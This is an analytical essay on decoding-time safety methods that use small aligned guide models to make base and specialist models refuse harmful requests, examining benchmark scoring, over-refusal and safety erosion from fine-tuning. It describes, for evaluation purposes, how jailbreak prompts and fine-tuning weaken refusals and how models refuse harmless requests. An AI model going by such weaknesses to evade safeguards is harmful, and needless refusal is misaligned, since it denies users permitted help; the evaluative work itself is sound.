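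On open TruthfulQA questions, Llama-2's instruct models scored 81.3% at 7B, 80.4% at 13B and 79.6% at 70B, so the reference score falls slightly as the model grows. The guided 70B model beat its instruct counterpart because it was more truthful (92.3% against 85.8%) and almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that guidance may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. This may partly explain the result, but the 7B guide also beat the 70B instruct model without a larger model's knowledge, so something else, such as caution, probably raises scores too.

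Gan and colleagues' XSTest sample is a much less convincing case, although small guides scored far above the instruct models on it. One combination scored 0.10 on the sample and 0.90 on the full test, a gap too large for the sample's size to explain. If the combination's true score were 0.90, a random sample of 100 would nearly always score between 0.84 and 0.96.

A change in scoring is more likely. The margins of error on the full test imply about 250 prompts, which is the number of safe prompts in XSTest, so 0.90 may be the share of harmless questions that the model answered. The sample score might be the share refused instead, since 0.10 and 0.90 add up to one. But two other combinations don't fit this explanation, since one scored 0.03 on the sample and 0.52 on the full test, and the other scored 0.02 and 0.47. Until the scoring is explained, these numbers are not evidence that a tiny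 guide is safer than an 8B instruct model.

Instruct models have also become harder to match as developers have improved their tuning. On 100 GSM8K problems, Gan and colleagues found that the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B solved 87% and 86%. With small guide models from other families, Nudging raised the base models' scores to between 27% and 67%, closing 21% to 65% of the gap. The success with Llama-2 and OLMo is therefore partly due to their instruct models being easier to match.

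### Changing the measure changes the reference

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct guided Llama-3.1-8B, the guide was also the reference model, so the guided model should have come very close to the reference. It did so on the judged-safe rate, closing nearly all of the gap on AdvBench. The guidance seems to have made the base model worse when measured by string matching, but that method misses this guide's polite refusals.

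Calculating a gap from string-match rates would require the instruct model's own rate, which Chawla and colleagues do not report. They do report the rate for the instruct model with AlignBeam added, but give it as 35.6% in one table and 99.0% in another, for what appears to be the same set-up.

They prefer string matching because they consider it conservative, and describe the gain it shows as a lower bound on the real improvement in safety. Their results make this hard to accept. Averaged over their five main targets, guidance raised the string-match refusal rate on AdvBench and HarmBench-Standard combined by 52.7 points, but the judged-safe rate by only 31.7 points. String matching showed the larger gain for every target.

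They attribute the difference to the base models' incoherent answers, which count as safe. This is reasonable, and it affects the gap closed too. The formula can be rearranged as

$$\text{gap closed} = 1 - \frac{\text{instruct} - \text{guided}}{\text{instruct} - \text{base}}$$

A higher base score narrows the gap between the base and instruct models, so the same shortfall is a larger share of it. On HarmBench-Contextual, the guided model falls 17.7 points short of the instruct model. With the base model's judged-safe rate of 53.2%, the guided model closes 61% of the gap. If only the base model's explicit refusals counted as safe, its score would be 8.1% and the guided model would close 80%. The fairest figure is probably between these, since some of the base model's harmless answers were presumably coherent. On AdvBench, the same change raises the result only from 97% to 98%, because the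 guided model has almost no shortfall.

### Copying needless refusals

An instruct model may also refuse harmless requests, and a guided model that copied all its refusals would close the gap completely but have the same fault. Wang, Zhu and Cheng measured a false refusal rate of 20.0% on XSTest for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Liu and colleagues used to guide their target models. A refusal rate above such a reference could easily be a bad sign.

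Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may be better calibrated, but Chawla and colleagues' results can't confirm it. They report 1.5% "accuracy" for it on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests, and conclude that the judge misclassifies its refusals. A simpler explanation is that the judge, which only labels answers safe or unsafe, marks an answer to a harmless prompt as correct when the answer is unsafe. That would explain why a filter that blocks unsafe answers scores 0.1% on the same set.

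It would also explain the instruct model's 44.4% on XSTest. This is 200 out of 450, the score for giving no harmful answer to any prompt, safe or unsafe. A model that refused every prompt would get the same score. These figures therefore suggest that the instruct model rarely writes anything harmful, but they don't show how many harmless questions it refuses.

### The guide by itself

Using the guide alone as a second reference would help with several of these problems. Anyone who can run a guided model already has the guide, so if the guide does better without the target, there is little reason to combine them.

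The table applies the formula to both the guided model's scores and the guide's own. The two code tests measure Python programming, and their reference is a version of the target tuned for code. The Nudging figures use average scores over the 11 reasoning and knowledge tests, except for Llama-3-70B.

| Target and method | Test | Gap closed, guide alone | Gap closed, guided target |
|---|---|---|---|
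| Llama-2-70B, proxy-tuning | Average of five tests | 76% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B, proxy-tuning | Average of five tests | 87% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B, proxy-tuning with a code guide | CodexEval | 78% | 71% |
| Llama-2-13B, proxy-tuning with a code guide | DS-1000 | 89% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70B, Nudging | 11 tests | 38% | 105% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Nudging | 11 tests | 70% | 93% |
| Llama-3-70B, Nudging | GSM8K | 78% | 67% |

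Proxy-tuning's best-known result is less impressive when compared with this control. The 7B guide alone closes 76% of the gap to the 70B instruct model, so adding the 70B base model contributes only about 11 percentage points. It contributes nothing on ToxiGen, the only one of the five tests that is mainly about safety, because the guide alone already produced no toxic text.

For code, the combination with Llama-2-13B was worse than the guide alone on both tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra general pretraining doesn't help once a model has been tuned for a specialist field. Guidance closed 71% of the gap on CodexEval, which would look like a success to a reader who didn't know that the smaller guide model did better alone.

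The control can also make a method look better. With Llama-2, Nudging closed the whole gap while its guide closed only 38%, so the large base model clearly contributed. With Llama-3-70B, the guide solved more GSM8K problems alone than together with the large base model. Comparing the combination only with the instruct counterpart, which solved 82.8%, would not show that the large base model lowered the guide's score. On MMLU, the combination scored 66.2% against the guide's 64.9%, so the large model's knowledge still helped a little with general questions.

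The control is hardest to find in tests of refusal, where it would matter most. Chawla and colleagues report no standalone scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the guide in their main experiments, so the only evidence is indirect. When they applied AlignBeam with this guide to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of responses judged safe rose from 83.6% to 86.1% on Sorry-Bench but fell from 62.2% to 52.0% on WildJailbreak. The guide seems to have made a safer model less safe on disguised requests, and its own score there is probably well below 62.2%. If so, this guide could not have raised the base model to its instruct counterpart's score on WildJailbreak, however well the method worked.

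Testing the guide alone would take little compute, since it is much smaller than its targets. It would probably do well on blunt harmful requests, which a small model can learn to refuse. Guiding a model is therefore worthwhile only if the result is nearly as safe as the guide and more useful, with both measured under the same settings. AlignBeam's published tests do not show this because their settings differed. For harmful prompts, the guide had a safety prompt and the program generated three candidates, while for mathematics and medical questions, the guide had a more permissive prompt and the program generated only one.

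The control doesn't work for every method. The small network that Zhu and colleagues use in TUSA can't answer anything alone, and their targets were already instruct models, so there was no instruct counterpart to serve as a ceiling either. Their baselines included ConfPO, a form of preference training that changes the target's weights. TUSA had the better overall score in 14 of 15 comparisons with ConfPO on safety benchmarks. Using the trained model as a baseline in this way seems sounder than treating it as an upper bound.

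### Why not just use the instruct model?

Someone who has the base model's instruct counterpart should normally use it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was safer than the guided base model on all five sets of harmful prompts and needs none of AlignBeam's extra computation. Adding AlignBeam to the instruct model did not help on AdvBench, where the judged-safe rate went from 99.8% to 99.6%.

This is a good objection to deploying these particular combinations, but not to the experiments. The method is meant for models without an instruct counterpart, but researchers test it on models that have one because they need the counterpart to estimate how much the method leaves undone.

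Fei and colleagues have newly released base models in mind, especially when an organisation would have to repeat heavily customised tuning. They point out that the reinforcement learning stage for Tulu 3 405B, an open model, took 11,776 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3, that is less than $24,000, which is not prohibitive for anyone able to run a model of that size. The other stages, the data and the failed runs cost more, so the argument for avoiding repeated tuning is stronger for small organisations and for models that change often.

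Specialist models are a better case. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, argue that people who use them often have only the specialist and whatever general-purpose models they can download, and that the aligned model the specialist came from is often unavailable. Their own test models weaken the second point, since they belong to the Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, whose developers all publish general instruct models.

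Their more persuasive argument is that the general model is better at refusing, while the specialist is better in its field. Replacing the specialist with a general instruct model would restore the refusals but lose the expertise the specialist was chosen for. A general instruct model can therefore serve as a reference for safety, but not as an upper bound on what the user wants, which is both safety and expertise.

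Chawla and colleagues mention "matching instruct upper-bounds" for their specialists but give no scores for them. In their main comparison, only Llama-3.1-8B has a full instruct reference, so the gap closed can't be calculated for the medical, financial or mathematical model. The right reference for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct isn't clear, because it is already an instruct model, tuned to solve mathematics problems with little attention to refusals, and a version with the same mathematical training and good safety training may not exist. For such a model, it is more practical to compare the guided model with the specialist alone and the guide alone.

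## Does the guided model recognise harm, or only refuse more often?

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Testing it on harmless prompts helps to distinguish the two. With AlignBeam, Llama-3.1-8B's string-match refusal rate rises from 11.0% to 22.3% on the harmless requests of OR-Bench-Hard, which is a real drawback. The rate also rises from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, but this increase is hard to interpret because it includes refusals of unsafe prompts.

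### Harmful and harmless prompts on the same subjects

The most useful comparison is between harmful and harmless prompts on similar topics. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) produced both kinds together in *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each one into five milder versions, then had three other models vote on whether each version was safe. Versions voted safe went into the harmless collection, and the rest went into the harmful set, OR-Bench-Toxic. OR-Bench-Hard is a sample of the harmless prompts that at least three leading models refused.

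Chawla and colleagues tested AlignBeam on both sets, but they describe OR-Bench-Toxic as prompts that only look harmful, and they count refusals there as mistakes. Cui and colleagues built that set to catch models that answer everything. One of its prompts asks how to manipulate financial records for personal gain while avoiding detection. Seven models ranked almost the same on OR-Bench-Toxic as on AdvBench, with a correlation of 0.991. The increase that Chawla and colleagues report as over-refusal is therefore mostly a gain in safety.

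| Model | OR-Bench-Toxic, refused | OR-Bench-Hard, refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 11.0% | 1.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B with AlignBeam | 56.8% | 22.3% | 34.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.9% | 8.2% | 0.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B with AlignBeam | 57.3% | 30.2% | 27.1 points |

Without guidance, the base models refused harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate. Guidance raised both refusal rates, but for the 8B model the increase was four times as large on the harmful set. The guided model therefore treats the two kinds of request differently, although it also wrongly refuses more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found that the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 91.0% of the harmful set and 31.0% of the hard harmless set, a difference of 60 points. They used GPT-4 to classify the answers, so the comparison with AlignBeam is only rough.

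False refusals can outnumber correct ones when most requests are harmless. On JailbreakBench, another test set, the guided 8B model refused 80% of the 100 harmful requests and 26% of the 100 harmless ones. If a service received 1,000 such requests and 100 were harmful, the model would refuse 80 harmful requests and 234 harmless ones at these rates, so about three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. Everyday harmless requests lead to far fewer false refusals. Llama-3-70B, for example, refused 37.7% of OR-Bench-Hard but only 2.2% of the full collection of 80,000 harmless prompts.

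String matching also exaggerates some of these rates, since a helpful answer about street art and the law might well contain the listed word "illegal". On harmful prompts, it can count harmful answers as refusals. The unguided 8B model used a listed phrase in 30 of 100 answers on JailbreakBench, but the judge rated only 11 answers safe, so at least 19 answers contained a listed phrase and were still judged unsafe.

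### Where the recognition comes from

The guide's tuning seems to supply much of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Replacing the tuned guide with its untuned base model cut refusals of the harmful requests in AdvBench by 25 points, but slightly raised refusals of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, from 22.3% to 25.4%. If tuning had only made the guide refuse more often, the replacement should have lowered both rates.

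A weak guide makes over-refusal much worse. Qwen2.5-7B-Base refused 62.8% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts with the 0.5-billion-parameter guide, but only 41.1% with the 7-billion-parameter guide. The 62.8% is not far below the 70.7% of HarmBench-Standard prompts it refused with the same small guide.

Lowering the guide's weight does not solve over-refusal. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard stayed between 19.2% and 20.2% at weights between 0.25 and 0.75. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the guide's own judgement limits how far refusals can fall. This is plausible, but they do not report how often the guide refuses these prompts by itself.

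The trade-off is common in ordinary instruct models too. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. But the size of the trade-off varies between models. Adding a safety prompt to one version of GPT-3.5 raised its refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. For a Mistral model, the increases were about 20 and 10 points.

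### What the 40.0% on XSTest counts

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made the unsafe prompts in *XSTest* by slightly editing safe ones, for example changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". They report results for the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues give a single over-refusal rate.

The published XSTest refusal rates include the unsafe prompts, which a model ought to refuse, as well as the safe ones. Qwen3-8B-Base has a rate of 28.2% with AlignBeam and 10.7% without guidance. No whole number of refusals out of the 250 safe prompts gives either percentage, but 127 and 48 refusals out of all 450 prompts do.

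For the guided Llama-3.1-8B, 40.0% means 180 refusals. If $u$ of them were refusals of unsafe prompts, the true over-refusal rate is

$$\frac{180-u}{250}$$

The false refusal rate could be anywhere from 0%, if all 180 refusals were correct, to 72%, if none were. If the model refused unsafe XSTest prompts as often as it refused HarmBench-Standard prompts, the false refusal rate would be about 8%. If it refused them as often as Sorry-Bench prompts, the rate would be about 23%. The rise in refusals from 5.6% to 40.0% may therefore consist mostly of correct refusals, but confirming this requires separate counts for safe and unsafe prompts.

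A very high combined refusal rate is more informative. The 0.5B guide brought Qwen2.5-7B-Base to 78.9%, or 355 refusals. At most 200 of these can have been correct, so the model refused at least 155 safe prompts, or 62% of them.

The mixed count also weakens the case for AlignBeam's judge, whose reported benefit is fewer needless refusals. Removing the judge raised the XSTest refusal rate from 40.0% to 46.4%, but refusals of harmful requests mostly rose too, so some of those 29 extra refusals were probably correct. The settings that gave 40.0% here also gave 24.4% in the test of different guide weights, an unexplained difference much larger than the 5.6 points between random seeds.

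### A fixed refusal as a control

The simplest alternative to AlignBeam uses no guide. It starts every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because" and lets the base model continue. Chawla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, along with filters based on Llama Guard, a classifier that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives refusal rates measured by string matching.

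| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench-Standard | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | JailbreakBench, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Fixed opener | 97.7% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 79.6% | 61.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama Guard on requests | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama Guard on answers | 99.4% | 98.2% | 83.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |

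On harmful prompts, the fixed opener does as well as AlignBeam. On AdvBench, 99.0% of responses were judged safe with the opener and 98.3% with AlignBeam, and on HarmBench-Standard the rate was 91.6% for both. The opener is the same for every request, whether harmful or not, so matching its results is no evidence that AlignBeam recognises harm. Any advantage AlignBeam has over the opener has to appear on harmless prompts.

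The table almost certainly understates AlignBeam's advantage there, which appears small. The fixed opener contains "I cannot", which is on the list of refusal phrases, so it would have scored 100% on every test if the program had counted it. The scores make sense only if the program checked the text after the opener. A user with a harmless question would still see "I cannot comply with that request" at the top of every answer, so the opener's real over-refusal rate is close to 100%, not 23.7%.

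AlignBeam's scored answers include their opening words, so its score of 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard means that at least 77.7% of its answers contained no listed refusal phrase anywhere. Some of those answers may be refusals in other words, but the guide clearly does not impose a refusal on every request. This selectivity is the main advantage that AlignBeam's extra computation gives it over a fixed string.

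### Filtering with Llama Guard

As a request filter, Llama Guard catches more harmful requests than AlignBeam but also blocks more harmless ones. Which of the two strikes the better balance depends on the set of harmful requests used, although Chawla and colleagues claim that AlignBeam's balance is substantially better. Subtracting the refusal rate on the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard from the rate on AdvBench gives 72 points for AlignBeam and 65 for Llama Guard. Llama Guard leads by 64 points to 57 when HarmBench-Standard replaces AdvBench, and by 51 to 39 when Sorry-Bench does.

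Subtraction gives equal weight to a missed harmful request and a needless refusal, which few operators would accept. A medical information service might prefer AlignBeam's lower false-refusal rate, while a service for children might prefer the filter. AlignBeam does not match Llama Guard on the harder harmful sets, although Chawla and colleagues say it does.

The request filter's reported slowdown, 4.1 to 6.0 times, is close to AlignBeam's. But Chawla and colleagues ran the filter with three candidate answers, as they did with proxy-tuning. A request filter normally needs to classify each request only once and can skip generation when it blocks one, so it should be much faster in ordinary use.

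### Disguised requests

The opening of an answer can go wrong in two ways. The guide may fail to start a refusal, or the target may abandon the refusal once it continues alone. The judged-safe rate combines them:

$$P(\text{safe}) = r\,c + (1-r)\,s$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers with a refusal phrase, $c$ is the share of those answers that are safe, and $s$ is the share of the other answers that are safe.

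On the disguised requests of WildJailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B with AlignBeam had a refusal rate of only 19.7% and a judged-safe rate of 30.1%. If every refusal held ($c = 1$), only about 13% of the other answers were safe. The main problem is therefore that most answers contained no refusal.

The short guided opening can't fully explain this, because the guide processes the whole request before it contributes its first token. If it had recognised the request as harmful, it could have started a refusal immediately. It may recognise the harm only once the answer becomes explicit, and by then the target model is generating text without guidance.

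A longer guided opening might then help, but it also led to more refusals of harmless prompts. In the depth test on Llama-3.1-8B, going from 10 to 20 guided tokens raised these refusals from 23.2% to 32.4% on OR-Bench-Hard and made little difference on AdvBench and HarmBench-Standard. The test did not include WildJailbreak, where extra depth would have had the most room to help.

### Refusing and then complying

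A target model can also apologise and then do what the user asked. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct did this so often with six guided tokens that Chawla and colleagues raised the number to 20 for that model. Its training included no examples of how to continue after "I cannot help with that".

The paper reports that 20 tokens made apparent refusals that end in harmful text less common but did not eliminate them, and it gives no count. The refusal and safety rates limit how common they can be. On AdvBench, 80.6% of the model's answers contained a refusal phrase, and the judge rated 91.3% of all answers safe. Even if every unsafe answer contained a refusal phrase, at least 89% of the apparent refusals were safe. On HarmBench-Standard, where the rates were 63.5% and 85.0%, the minimum is only 76%, so up to a quarter of the apparent refusals could have ended in harmful text. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench,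 at least 98% were safe.

The limit of 150 tokens per answer adds some uncertainty. Chawla and colleagues argue that it understates safety, since a long preamble may use up the tokens before the model refuses. But the limit could equally cut off harmful text that would have come later.

They also suggest ending the answer as soon as a refusal phrase appears. This would stop a model from complying after it refuses, but would also cut off useful answers. Röttger and colleagues describe GPT-4 answering a question about a dead hamster with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", which a phrase list counts as a refusal. Stopping early would also turn partial refusals into full ones. Llama-2-70B-Chat, with its original system prompt, partially refused 21.6% of safe prompts, often rejecting a literal reading and then answering the real question.

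### Conditions the tests left out

Chawla and colleagues used single English prompts of up to 200 tokens and scored all answers automatically. They did not test adaptive attacks, in which an attacker knows the defence and designs prompts to get around it. They treat the WildJailbreak result as a rough lower bound on how vulnerable the method is, which seems right, because its prompts were not written with AlignBeam in mind.

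The tests also did not cover conversations with several turns. A user can build up context gradually, and the target may already have written a lot of text without guidance by the time a harmful request arrives. In other languages, if the target's tokeniser splits common refusal words, AlignBeam drops those tokens, and the guide's preference for refusing may be lost.

Human judges would help with the ambiguous cases, and the work is manageable for a set the size of XSTest. Röttger and colleagues had two people label each of the 450 answers from every model, and the labels agreed for at least 93.8% of prompts. Human labels can differ greatly from the results of string matching. For Mistral-7B-Instruct with a safety prompt, people judged that the model fully refused 87.5% of the unsafe prompts and partially refused another 9%, while string matching gave a refusal rate of 67%.

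### Monitoring the whole answer

A safeguard that keeps checking past the opening of an answer could catch both disguised requests and abandoned refusals. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to check the answer every 20 tokens, and holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer before showing them to the user. If the classifier finds a problem, the program deletes the buffer and tries again, up to five times.

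They tested several ways of rewriting the deleted text with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without intervention, 12.28% of its answers were harmful. In the table, quality is the share of comparisons won against GPT-4o.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01% |
| Rollback, then ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.34% |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63% |
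| Rollback, then self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95% |

Contrastive decoding at full strength ruined the answers when the program applied it to every token, but preserved most of their quality when the program used it only after an alarm. The self-criticism method does even better. It prompts the model to explain what was wrong with its text, starting with an apology, and inserts the explanation before the model continues. A larger buffer reduced harmful answers to about 1% but made the wait longer. With a small buffer, extra attempts stopped helping once the rate of harmful answers reached about 4.5%.

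This is good evidence for monitoring, but the target was already an instruct model. A base model might not follow the request to criticise itself, and resampling alone helped little even with an instruct model. The obvious adaptation is to have an aligned guide write the replacement text, but Hu and colleagues did not test that. They also did not report a separate rate of false refusals. Their harm scores come from a classifier, which may miss some of the same harmful answers as the classifier that triggers the rollback.

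Training can teach a model to retract text it has already written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained base models to produce a reset token after an unsafe beginning. The program then discards the text generated before that token. With Llama-3-8B, 1.5% of the trained model's answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same training stages but no resets. The model was also safer than this baseline under four kinds of attack, including one designed to defeat the resets.

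The trained model reset on 49.9% of the safety prompts, far more often than the baseline gave unsafe answers, so many resets were probably unnecessary. A needless reset is less serious than a needless refusal, because the model can still answer on its second try. Resetting added about a second to the average wait on safety prompts, and the model almost never reset on ordinary ones. The main tests used harmful prompts and general questions, so they don't show how the model handles harmless requests that look harmful.

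Later versions avoid restarting the whole answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to return to the last safe point, which suits a long, mostly harmless answer that turns toxic partway through. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a model that names the type of violation and then specifies how far to go back. An operator can adjust how readily the model backtracks for each type.

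All three backtracking methods change the target's weights, so they are not decoding-time substitutes for safety tuning. A developer could instead give the guide deeper safety training, such as the staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. The target would benefit only if the program kept using the guide later in the answer, but AlignBeam stops using it after six tokens.

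## Does the transfer hold for medical, financial, mathematical and coding models?

A specialist model may fail to refuse harmful requests because its developer started from a base model that never had safety training, or because specialist training removed some of an instruct model's safety behaviour. Papers often call both cases "erosion", but only the second involves a loss, and the two may respond differently to a guide.

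### How harmless training weakens refusals

In the best-known study of this loss, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass over popular instruction datasets that were meant only to make models more useful. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

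| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

They suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training on helpful answers may make it less likely to refuse. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally damaged safety more, but extra passes over the data did not always make it worse. Mixing 250 safety examples into GPT-3.5's Alpaca training lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 did not lower it further.

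Later papers sometimes overstate this result. Chawla and colleagues cite it for the claim that 100 harmless examples can undo safety training, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites it, with three other studies, for much the same claim. But the 100 examples in Qi's experiment were harmful, and they raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate from 0.3% to 80.0%. A small, carefully chosen set of harmless examples may still do damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that selected harmless examples resembling harmful ones in the model's internal activity or gradients, and found that training on them weakened safety.

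Alpaca and Dolly are general datasets, so these experiments do not show what medical or financial training does. Newer studies of specialist training find smaller and less consistent effects. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data. In the models that had safety training, the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points, with the largest rise, 10.3 points, in Gemma-2 2B trained on healthcare data. The training changed under 0.5% of the weights, so heavier training could do more harm.

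One model at first seemed to lose most of its safety because it wrote refusals with curly apostrophes, while the phrase list used to detect refusals contained only straight ones.

The effect of medical training on safety also varies between models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that it made UltraMedical safer and Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe, while the effect on MedGemma depended on its size. A model that still refuses plain harmful requests may have become easier to attack. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of 100 plain AdvBench requests, but the GCG attack succeeded against it 31% of the time.

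A specialist model's safety seems to depend more on its starting model than on its field. In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained specialists from both the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. Those built on the base model gave harmful answers to between 31.6% and 38.4% of AdvBench requests, depending on the field, compared with at most 0.7% for those built on the chat model. The base-model specialists were therefore unsafe mostly because they had never had safety training.

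### Guiding the opening of a specialist's answer

Chawla and colleagues say the safety of their medical and financial models had eroded, but they did not test either model before its specialist training. Both refused slightly more HarmBench-Standard prompts than the general base model Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 15.0%. The mathematics model had a chat format but, by their account, had not been trained to refuse.

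AlignBeam uses a guide model to steer the opening of an answer. The table shows its results with the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model guiding each of the medical, financial, mathematical and coding models.

| Test set | Measure | MedLlama-3-8B | Finance-Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Standard | Refused | 16.8% → 78.4% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% |
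| HarmBench-Standard | Judged safe | 35.3% → 88.6% | 64.1% → 91.0% | 41.9% → 85.0% |
| HarmBench-Contextual | Refused | 9.7% → 69.4% | 30.6% → 80.6% | 9.7% → 61.3% |
| HarmBench-Contextual | Judged safe | 25.8% → 87.1% | 79.0% → 90.3% | 53.2% → 79.0% |
| AdvBench | Refused | 40.2% → 91.7% | 29.6% → 94.8% | 11.2% → 80.6% |
| AdvBench | Judged safe | 59.2% → 99.0% | 78.5% → 98.1% | 46.9% → 91.3% |
| Sorry-Bench | Refused | 18.0% → 63.2% | 55.2% → 65.7% | 13.2% → 45.0% |
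| Sorry-Bench | Judged safe | 31.1% → 72.3% | 67.0% → 77.3% | 38.2% → 65.7% |
| WildJailbreak (harmful part) | Refused | 14.1% → 16.2% | 42.7% → 33.2% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| WildJailbreak (harmful part) | Judged safe | 22.5% → 27.1% | 43.2% → 41.4% | 19.2% → 25.6% |

The transfer clearly holds on plain harmful requests. Refusals on HarmBench-Standard rose by 51 to 62 percentage points, close to the general base model's gain of 65 points. The mathematics model did worst, even though the guide controlled its first 20 tokens instead of six. The financial model's judged-safe rate rose less than the others' because it started at 64.1%.

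The weakness on disguised requests carries over too. The financial model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak fell by 9.5 points. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to a change of wording, with the guide's polite refusals replacing cautious phrases that happened to be on the list. But the judged-safe rate also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4% in their table, although their text says it rose. The difference is only about 24 of 1,315 prompts and may be chance.

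They also argue that the medical model was weakest on HarmBench-Contextual because its prompts use clinical language. This is doubtful because HarmBench-Contextual attaches general harmful requests to passages of text, and the general base model gained even more on it than the medical model did.

A better test of medical safety is a set of 900 harmful medical prompts, covering prescription misuse, dangerous diets, unethical communication and discriminatory care. Guidance raised the share of answers judged safe from 77.3% to 96.8%, cutting unsafe answers from about 204 to 29. The refusal rate measured by string matching rose only from 15.3% to 34.4%. Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to refusals in clinical wording that string matching missed, and their list of phrases does omit "I can't". But Llama Guard, which judged the answers, is a general safety classifier and could also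 have missed advice that was harmful in ways only a doctor would notice.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns harmless questions. A general guide can treat a clinician's questions about overdoses or drug interactions as dangerous. Chawla and colleagues say that needless refusals rose for every pair of models, but they give no figures for these three specialists and had no set of harmless clinical questions.

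### A specialist that was already safe

The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from a wealth-management model. Chawla and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training only a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of responses judged safe at each stage.

| Test set | Original instruct model | After wealth-management training | With AlignBeam added |
|---|---|---|---|
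| AdvBench | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench-Standard | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| HarmBench-Contextual | 98.4% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 83.6% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| WildJailbreak (harmful part) | 62.2% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

The training did weaken the model on Sorry-Bench, and AlignBeam restored what it had lost. The result on HarmBench-Contextual looks similar, although a drop of eight points there amounts to only five prompts. Chawla and colleagues also report a loss of 3.6 points on HarmBench-Standard, but this loss does not appear in their tables.

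WildJailbreak, the hardest test, showed the opposite pattern. Financial training made the model much safer on disguised requests, but AlignBeam removed nearly all of that gain, making the model nearly 20 points less safe. One possible reason is that a model trained on customer-service replies answers long, odd prompts with something bland and off-topic, which counts as safe. A guide that steers the model back towards the request could then make its answers more harmful.

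The guided wealth-management model would also have refused many harmless requests. It used a listed refusal phrase in 53.0% of its answers to JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and 30.6% of those to OR-Bench-Hard. There are no matching figures for the unguided model, so it is unclear how many of these refusals the guide caused.

### Was the specialist skill preserved?

Chawla and colleagues report that guidance reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points in both mathematics and medicine. But they used a lighter setting than in the safety tests, with a permissive prompt for the guide, so no experiment shows that the same configuration is both safe and accurate.

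The mathematics result is still useful because DeepSeek-Math's score on GSM8K was high enough to have plenty of room to fall. It went from 77.0% to 76.6%, a difference of about five problems. All three ways of handling tokens that split between vocabularies gave 76.6%, although one of them led to clearly higher refusal rates than the other two. The permissive guide probably changed very little of what the model wrote.

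The medical result shows almost nothing about whether guidance reduces the model's medical ability. The model scored 13.1% on MedQA before guidance and 12.7% after it. Guessing would score 25% if the questions had four options, as in the usual version of MedQA, and a Llama-2-7B specialist that Wang and colleagues trained scored 42.7%. The low score therefore reflects the test more than the model's medical knowledge, and it left little room for a drop that the test could detect.

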